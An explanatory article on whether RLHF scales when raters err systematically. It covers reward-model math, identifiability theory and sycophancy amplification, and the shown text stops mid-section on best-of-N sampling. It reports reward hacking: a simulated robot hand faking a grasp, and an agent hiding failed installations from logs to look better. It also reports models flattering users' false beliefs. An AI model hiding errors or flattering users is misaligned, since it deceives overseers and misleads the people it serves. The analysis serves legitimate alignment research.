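# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback can scale when raters make systematic errors

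## How human ratings become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Developers use RLHF for goals that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its present form in 2017, using video games and simulated robots, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known.

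RLHF is now one of several methods that developers apply after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so its training signal is what people like.

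People misjudge some kinds of answer, often in the same direction. If raters share an error, it becomes part of the training target. Whether RLHF can keep working as systems improve depends a good deal on what happens to that error.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model was the starting policy, where "policy" means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

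The contractors then acted as raters. For each of some 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 paired comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them. Raters could have scored each response instead, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues had found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people compare more consistently than they score.

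Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only gaps matter: adding ten points to every response changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts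 to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the response the rater preferred and *y<sub>l</sub>* the one the rater passed over.

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), the policy π maximises

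$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π<sub>ref</sub>. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it learned from. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that without the penalty, language models often drift into nonsense that happens to score well.

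OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this last stage. People take part again only if developers collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and refit the reward model.

The method worked well, and any account of RLHF's flaws has to be consistent with its gains. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should add nothing to the source text, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, though Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

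### True quality, human approval and learned reward

The 85% figure measures how often raters liked a response, which can differ from how often the response was better. People often confuse three quantities. *True quality* is how good a response actually is, *human approval* is how raters judge it, and *learned reward* is the score the reward model gives it. RLHF directly increases learned reward, and the other two rise only to the extent that they are correlated with it.

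Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong, and in one variant they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless repeated volleys. The labels in this test came from software that read the game's true reward, so rater error did not cause the failure. The reward model's training data had not included this kind of play, and the learned reward stopped matching the judgements it was based on. Collecting fresh comparisons during training fixes this kind of gap, but other kinds need different repairs.

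In the other case, OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts on video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, the robot instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object while holding nothing. The reward model correctly predicted what raters would approve, but the camera view had misled them. New comparisons from the same camera would have produced more approval of the same behavior. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

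That repair was easy, but someone had to know that the hand was empty. Casper and colleagues classify this as a case of partial observability, meaning that the raters could not see something that affected quality. The same problem arose with torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, in the 2017 paper. The standard versions of its robotics tasks penalised large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That adjustment is sensible in a benchmark, but large torques would still wear out a real robot's joints.

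### Random and systematic error

Raters also make ordinary slips, and RLHF copes with those quite well. What matters is whether the errors have a direction.

Suppose 101 raters vote independently on which of two responses is better, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*, by Owen, Grofman and Feld, states that as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% when individual accuracy is above one half and zero when it is below. Averaging cancels random error because it has no consistent direction, but preserves systematic error, or rating bias, which has the same direction across some class of cases.

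Raters can have acceptable average accuracy and still be wrong most of the time on some kinds of question. If nine questions in ten are ordinary and raters get 60% of them right, while the tenth is misleading and they get 40% right, a single rater is right 58% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 independent raters raises overall accuracy to about 88%, but lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 40% to 2%.

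Real raters are not independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even voters who never speak to each other share evidence, concepts and surroundings, and when these mislead one voter, they tend to mislead the rest. The exact percentages above are therefore idealised, but the direction of the effect carries over to RLHF.

Random and systematic errors also affect the reward model differently. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, a response that would win 90% of comparisons by attentive raters wins 86%. Errors of this type shrink the margin but leave the better response ahead. If raters instead choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one 70% of the time on some class of questions, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the wrong answer a lead of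 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Collecting a thousand more comparisons would make the estimate of that lead more precise without reducing it.

Developers cannot reliably spot such cases by checking whether raters agree. The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied none agreed about 77% of the time. The separate group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters. This is good evidence that the policy had not merely learned the quirks of one small team, but it does not rule out errors common to both groups, because raters who share a misconception will agree with each other.

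### The argument that rating errors limit RLHF

These pieces fit together into an argument with four premises.

1. **Raters err predictably.** On some classes of case most raters prefer the worse response, and someone who knows the class can say beforehand which way they will lean.
2. **The reward model learns the errors.** Its task is to predict raters' choices, and on these cases a correct prediction means a higher score for the worse response.
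3. **Training seeks the errors out.** The policy shifts towards whatever scores well, including responses that score better than they deserve.
4. **Capability does not remove them.** A stronger reward model predicts raters more accurately, mistakes included, and a stronger policy is better at finding responses that benefit from those mistakes.

If all four hold, then on the affected cases RLHF will at some point raise approval without raising quality, and it may lower quality.

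The inventors of the method saw much of this from the start. OpenAI's 2017 post, co-written by Paul Christiano, acknowledged that the algorithm could do no better than the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and that it sometimes produced policies that trick evaluators. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the argument more bluntly in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Human raters, Yudkowsky wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors. Yudkowsky concluded that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. That conclusion needs further assumptions about how powerful the system is and what it can do to its raters, so the four premises can be true even if the conclusion is false.

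Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They classed carelessness and poor camera angles as tractable. The fundamental problems included people's inability to judge performance well on difficult tasks and the fact that people can be misled. They also called the boundary soft, which seems right because giving raters better tools might count as either improving RLHF or replacing it.

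Some of these premises are more secure than others. The claim that raters err predictably is a factual one about people, and its force depends on how common and how large the errors are. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, it follows almost directly from the loss function that the reward model learns those errors, although a cruder model might perform better by missing a subtle bias. Whether training finds the errors depends on what the policy can produce and how far the penalty lets it move. Theoretical work on amplification examines when a small bias in ratings becomes a large one in behaviour. The premise about capability, which is easy to overstate, is only that capability need not remove the errors, partly because ratings alone can leave true quality undetermined. Capable models might still help raters make fewer errors.

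In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would cause more than a small loss of value in a few places. The other replies that an approximation is harmless when it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in many situations, and strong optimisation leads into those situations. The first participant is not fully persuaded, and points out that training on ratings also reinforces a good deal of behaviour that really is good. The disagreement cannot be settled by argument alone, because it depends on how wrong raters are about the particular responses that training makes common. Sycophancy in commercial chatbots, where a model endorses a user's false or unsound view, is a familiar candidate for such a response.

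### Four meanings of "scale"

People who ask whether RLHF scales may have any of four things in mind, and the answers can differ.

They may mean the *number of ratings*. More ratings shrink random error and leave systematic error where it was, for the reasons above.

They may mean the *size of the reward model*, which need not grow in step with anything else. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, because it saved computing power and training a larger one could be unstable. A larger reward model should make fewer mistakes about what raters prefer, which helps with failures like the endless volley in Pong but offers no obvious help with the robot hand.

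The effect of *policy capability* is harder to predict. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which more capable agents were more likely to reward hack, meaning they scored well on a faulty measure while failing at the real goal. But a more capable policy also gives more correct answers, so raters see fewer bad ones that they could mistake for good. Which effect is larger may well vary by task.

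Finally, *optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards high learned reward and away from its starting point. Longer training and a smaller β both increase it. Developers can also apply it without further training through best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N from 4 to 400 adds no ratings and changes neither model, but the developer then selects from a hundred times as many responses, any of which the reward model may overrate.

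## Theory: what ratings alone cannot reveal

With unlimited ratings, a developer would know exactly how often raters prefer any response to any other. Whether those frequencies also reveal which response is better depends on what the developer can assume about the raters.

Suppose raters see everything relevant and follow the Bradley–Terry model with true quality as the reward, so that all their errors are random. Each preference frequency then corresponds to exactly one gap in quality, and together the gaps determine the quality of every response, up to an added constant that affects no decision. Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2023, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024)
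 uses it as the baseline for studying raters who see less. If raters may also make systematic errors, their preferences are no longer guaranteed to determine the quality of the responses.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

Take a medical question with two candidate answers. Answer A recommends a drug, and answer B recommends waiting. A large pool of raters prefers A 70% of the time, which could happen in either of two worlds:

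| | Accurate raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A | B |
| How often raters pick the better answer | 70% | 30% |
| How often raters pick A | 70% | 70% |

In the world with accurate raters, the drug works and most raters know enough to recognise good advice. In the world with biased raters, patients do better by waiting, but people like answers that recommend doing something.

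If the developer collects *n* independent ratings, the probability that exactly *k* of them favour A is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{\,n-k}$$

in both worlds. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 whatever *n* and *k* are, so by Bayes' rule the ratings leave the odds between the worlds exactly where they started. Ten million ratings do no better than ten, and a more intelligent learner would calculate the same ratio.

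Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer A 70% of the time, A has a lead of 0.85 points. That lead is the sum of a difference in quality and a bias, and the ratings alone cannot separate the two. A might be better by 0.85 with no bias, or worse by 0.85 with a bias of 1.7 in its favour.

Suppose choosing the wrong answer results in a loss of *d*. A learner that always picks A then loses nothing in one world and *d* in the other. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected loss of *d*/2 in both worlds, and no strategy based on ratings can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

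This does not make the world with biased raters likely. A developer who has good reason to think raters are usually right about such questions should choose A. A language model may also have read clinical trials that favour waiting. But that knowledge comes from outside the ratings, and the usual loss function does not reward the model for using it, because in both worlds the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 70% preference for A. Weak-to-strong experiments examine the empirical question of how far strong models rely on their own knowledge when their supervisors err.

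### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. "Raters choose the better answer" sounds simpler than "raters choose the worse answer because they like action". In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined whether a preference for simplicity can separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

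Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). Even if the observer knows this behaviour perfectly in every situation, any reward function is compatible with it. They prove this by pairing any *R* with the planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

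That planner is obviously silly, and one would hope that a preference for simplicity excludes it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They then list three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to do the opposite, and fails perfectly.
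- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way regardless.

Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three contain very little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. If (*p*, *R*) fits, then so does (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them barely lengthens the program, so one that describes a person's real values is hardly shorter than one that describes their exact opposite.

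A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and present it as a conjecture. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They prove their results about degenerate explanations, but the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always design a strange language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

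Standard RLHF resembles the first explanation in the list, with some random noise added. It assumes that the answer raters choose more often is better. This assumption is simple and often correct, but in the world with biased raters it leads RLHF to select the wrong answer.

The theorem still leaves room for progress. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them, combined with plenty of data, would be enough. Many rating errors are also easier to handle than the theorem suggests. Whether patients recover faster by waiting is a medical fact that researchers can establish without a theory of the rater's psychology. The theorem matters most for questions such as what makes advice wise, where the main evidence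 is people's own judgement.

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without the formalism in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered it wide open.

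Christiano argued that machine learning normally improves by making its models more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy does not help identify them. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". Simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

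### Testing a formula for the cost of bias

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper by Gaikwad (2025), gives a formula for how the harm from biased ratings depends on the number of queries. Checking the algebra shows that the harm cannot shrink as queries increase, although the formula at first suggests that it could shrink quickly.

In the paper's model, a fraction α of prompts are "hard", and there are two possible worlds, + and −, which disagree about the better action on the hard prompts. In world +, a label on a hard prompt favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε. In world −, it does so with probability ½ − ε. Labels on all other prompts are coin tosses. The quantity γ is the value lost by adopting the policy that suits the wrong world. Gaikwad's main theorem states that after *n* queries, the worst-case expected loss is at least

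$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

If α and ε are both 0.1, this lower limit falls below a ten-thousandth of γ after 1,000 queries. In another theorem, the paper concludes that a learner given a flag that marks the hard prompts can reduce the loss to any target η with about ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries. With the same α and ε, reaching 1% of γ takes roughly 2,300 queries.

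To check this, take a hard prompt with two actions, *a* and *b*, where *a* is better in world + and *b* is better in world −.

- In world +, the label favours the better action with probability ½ + ε. The better action is *a*, so the label favours *a* with probability ½ + ε.
- In world −, the label favours the better action with probability ½ − ε. The better action is *b*, so the label favours *b* with probability ½ − ε, and *a* with probability ½ + ε.

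The labels have the same distribution in both worlds. This is the medical example again, with ε = 0.2.

The error is in how Gaikwad measures what each label reveals. κ(ε) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε and one that lands heads with probability ½ − ε. These are the probabilities that the label favours the better action, but a learner cannot observe whether it does without already knowing which action is better. A learner observes only whether the label favours *a* or *b*, and the divergence for that observation is zero.

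The main theorem's inequality still holds, but it is far too weak. When the divergence is zero, the exponential factor equals 1 for every *n*. If the two worlds are mirror images, no learner can guarantee an expected loss below γ/2, however many queries it makes.

The theorem about the flag fails outright. Its proof depends on inferring the world from the majority label on the flagged prompts, but the majority favours *a* in both worlds. Knowing where raters are biased is not enough to determine the direction of their bias.

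Gaikwad's calculation does apply if raters lean towards the better action by ε in both worlds. The labels would then differ between the worlds, and a majority vote would identify the better action, but these raters make only random errors. If raters instead leaned *away* from the better action in both worlds, and the learner knew it, the learner could reverse the majority vote and learn just as much.

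The flag would still be useful if the developer also had some comparisons for which someone had established the right answer. Gaikwad proposes using such "held out adjudicated comparisons" to estimate ε. In the two-world model, one of these on a hard prompt shows which world the developer is in. If a tenth of prompts are hard, a developer who chooses prompts at random must adjudicate ten on average to reach a hard one, while a developer with the flag needs to adjudicate only one. Actual raters have many biases in different directions, so the developer would need adjudicated comparisons for each bias.

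### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in these examples simply have a bias, but Lang and colleagues show how one can arise in a rater who reasons sensibly and cannot see everything, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Their rater sees a record of what an AI system did, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever record has the higher expected value under that belief.

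In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software on a computer and the rater sees only the log. The agent has earned 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. It gains another 10 points if the installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, but it loses another point if it hides a failure this way. Successful installations appear in the log either way.

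Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. When the log shows the driver and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5). A rater who considers these equally likely values the log at −2. An openly logged failure is worth −4, and the rater can see that it is. Hiding the failure therefore makes things worse but look better. Averaging over success and failure gives:

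| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. More generally, if hiding errors loses the agent *r* points, RLHF selects hiding over open logging whenever the rater, on seeing a silent log, thinks the probability of a cover-up is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the rater must be more than 83% sure of a cover-up for RLHF to select open logging. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, the learned behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

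Making raters more suspicious does not always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, which yields a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure will mark the agent down for stopping. RLHF then favours attempting the installation openly, even though its expected value is −2.5, because an open attempt shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

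Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, where the rater overestimates the agent more than they would the best policy, making the agent look better. They call the pointless installation *overjustification*, where the rater underestimates the agent less than they would the best policy, but the agent achieves less true value. They prove that when each state of the world always produces the same observation, and RLHF favours a suboptimal policy over the best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The theorem depends only on which policy scores best, not on whether the agent intends to deceive.

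The rater's main mistake is to hold a fixed belief about silent logs. Once training has produced an agent that always tries CUDA and always hides errors, a silent log always means a hidden failure, but the rater still assigns failure a 50% chance. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy would value that policy correctly, though they regard such a rater as unrealistic.

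If the developer knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log and built this into the reward model, it would help, but it would not be enough to determine the values in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error-hiding was switched on, so the ratings can only determine the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward model could give a huge score to success with hiding on and a correspondingly low score to success with hiding off, and still predict every rating perfectly. An agent trained on those scores would hide its errors. In a companion example, where the agent installs a Python package, the ratings and the rater's beliefs together are enough to determine the values.

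Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater to test standard RLHF and a version that included the rater's beliefs in four settings. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four. The other version got three right, although they attributed one of those to luck because the theory still predicted ambiguity there. The environments had only a handful of states, so the results prove that the failures are possible but don't show how common they are. Real raters' beliefs would be much harder to specify and would differ from person to person.

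### The objection from label noise

Neural networks are good at learning from bad labels, and some people in online debates about Yudkowsky's argument have asked why human ratings should be any different. The main evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues' *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified 91% of test images correctly.

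With enough data, a network can learn from these labels because the correct label, though a small minority overall, is still the most common one. A random label is correct one time in ten, so 100 random labels plus the clean one include about eleven correct labels and about ten of each wrong digit.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. They did not test noise beyond that point, and their noise could depend on the true digit but not on the individual image. Their experiments therefore show robustness when the correct label is still the most common, which it is not under systematic rating errors. Comparisons between two responses also have a smaller margin for error, because every mistake goes to the same wrong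 label.

A better version of the objection depends on which cases the network treats as similar. The raters described earlier are usually right on ordinary questions but usually wrong on the rarer misleading ones. Overall, they are right 58% of the time, so a network that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart may learn to favour the better answer on both. A network that can recognise misleading questions will fit the ratings more closely by favouring the worse answer on them. So a rating bias can average out if it is hard to detect, but greater capability may make it easier to detect. With random labels, greater capability helped. When Rolnick and colleagues used 100 noisy labels per clean one, the simplest network reached only about 40% accuracy.

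### What restores identifiability

Something other than ratings has to distinguish the worlds, and one candidate is a *known error model*. If the developer of the medical system knows that raters favour action over waiting by 1.7 points regardless of merit, they can subtract this from A's lead of 0.85 and find that B is better by 0.85. Lang and colleagues prove that where beliefs and ratings together leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred values. But practical error models need an estimate of the raters' error from a source other than the ratings they are meant to correct.

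*Trusted labels* can supply the missing information. Suppose the two medical worlds are equally likely to begin with, and an independent expert who is right 90% of the time says that B is better. The probability that B is better rises from 50% to 90%. If two more such experts agree, it rises to 99.9%.

A few trusted labels can also make many unreliable ones useful. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on image and text classification in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. They trained a network to predict the unreliable labels, then ran it on the trusted examples to estimate how often each true class received each wrong label. They then trained a second network so that its predictions, adjusted for these error rates, would match the unreliable labels.

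In one test on handwritten digits, Hendrycks and colleagues switched labels to a particular wrong digit, at rates from 0% to 100%. With the smallest set of trusted labels, the average error across those rates was about 50% without correction and 3.4% with it. A network trained on the trusted labels alone had an error of about 38%, so most of the information came from the unreliable labels once the pattern of errors was known. The method assumes that errors depend mainly on the true class rather than on the particular example. Raters' errors may also depend on an answer's topic, tone and length, so a developer might need trusted labels covering each of these. The trusted labels must also be free of the raters' bias, since experts who share that bias would only confirm it.

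*Checkable outcomes* don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A developer can run a program, follow up patients, or check whether CUDA is installed. When the outcome takes time, hindsight feedback lets raters judge an answer after seeing its consequences, or a simulation of them. However, an outcome check is only as reliable as what it measures. The installation log recorded outcomes, but the agent could control what went into it.

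## Theory: how optimisation amplifies a rating bias

When raters slightly prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief, optimisation can turn this preference into a large change in the model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and work out the conditions under which it happens.

They study one form of sycophancy, agreement with a false claim that the user states or implies. The first part of their analysis applies to any measurable behaviour in a response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), for example, applies similar logic to raters under sustained strain, which may change what they reward whether or not a response agrees with anyone.

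### How training reweights responses

The RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, has an exact solution if the policy can take any form. Let *s* = 1/β be the optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this pressure, the inverse of the more common convention.) The best policy is then

$$\pi_s(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training creates no new responses. It changes how often the policy gives responses that it could already have given. If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies their relative probability by *e<sup>s</sup>*, which is about 2.7 at a pressure of 1 and 55 at a pressure of 4.

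Now let *g* measure some behaviour, such as agreement with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes its average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{s\,r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur alongside high values of *e<sup>sr</sup>* in the starting policy's responses.

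If each response either agrees with the claim or corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e<sup>sr</sup>* over the agreeing responses and *m*<sub>0</sub> is its average over the corrections. Under weak pressure, *e<sup>sr</sup>* is close to 1 + *sr*, so only the average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections.

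### Where the reward gap comes from

The Bradley–Terry model equates the log-odds that raters prefer one response to another with the difference in the two responses' rewards. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over every pair of an agreeing response and a correction, and prove that the average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing responses and corrections. If raters favour the agreeing response 73% of the time in every such pair, the gap is about 1.

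The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response, so the gap does not result from scarce data or a small model.

The bias also depends on the prompt, so balancing the data between opposing views does not remove it. Raters might prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user says taxes are too high or too low. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, even though the data are balanced between the two sides of the tax debate.

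Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which case the reward gap can differ from the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the bias favours agreement (0.32) but the fitted rewards slightly favour correction (−0.07). Most raters in the example prefer *b* to *d*, *d* to *c*, and *c* to *b*, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. They also prove that a small enough misfit cannot reverse the bias. If all true and predicted preference rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the raters' bias is 1, the reward gap must favour agreement as long as the predictions are off by less than 9 percentage points on average.

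### A worked example

In one prompt from their experiments, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and says they think it can, which is wrong. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user 20% of the time, and raters favour agreement 73% of the time, so that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e<sup>s</sup>*. The last column of the table shows the result for a better-informed starting policy that agrees only 1% of the time.

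| Optimisation pressure | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 65% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.6% |

At a pressure of 4, the policy that started at 20% agrees more often than the 73% of the time that raters prefer agreement. This happens because RLHF converts the raters' preference into one extra point for agreement, then trains the policy to increase its score rather than to match the 73%.

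*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula for two answers and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which is a pressure of 10 to 100. At a pressure of 10, if the two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one, the best policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

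Only the product of the pressure and the reward gap affects the result, so a much smaller bias can have the same effect if the pressure is higher. If raters favour agreement 55% of the time, a pressure of 10 has the same effect as a pressure of 2 in the table. Actual training may have less effect than these figures suggest, because it can stop well short of the best policy. Pressures from different systems are hard to compare, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure.

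### Whether a confident model is safe

Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. In their formula, the change in agreement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate of agreement. This factor is 0.16 when *p* is 20% and only 0.0099 when *p* is 1%.

The table supports the remark at a pressure of 1, where the better-informed policy's agreement rises by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other policy. But at a pressure of 4 it rises by about 35 points, almost half the other policy's 73. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is still 16 times smaller for the better-informed policy, but the formula also divides by *Z*, which is about 1.5 for that policy and 11.7 for the other.

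A low starting rate of agreement mostly delays the problem. Agreement reaches 50% at a pressure of 1.4 if it starts at 20%, at 4.6 if it starts at 1%, and at 9.2 if it starts at 0.01%. Each hundredfold reduction in the starting rate therefore adds only about 4.6 units to the pressure required. A low starting rate offers more protection when the behaviour is extremely rare, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces during training. A policy that would agree once in a million attempts may never do so in training.

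The starting rate must also be measured after the user has stated the false belief, when it may be much higher than the model's error rate on the question alone. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer, let it answer, and then had the user suggest a wrong one. On the 20% of questions where the models were most certain, the Llama and Mistral chat models switched to the user's answer nearly every time, while Qwen's did so about a quarter of the time.

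RLHF is not the only possible cause of this. Before any post-training, the Llama model switched its answer about half the time, regardless of how certain it had been. In the Tülu 3 family, models changed their answers in response to a simple "are you sure?" most often after training to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced this. But the experiment shows that knowing the answer is different from being confident in the sense the theory requires.

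### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling amplifies bias in a similar way. Let *U* be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of *N* responses changes the average of a behaviour *g* by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

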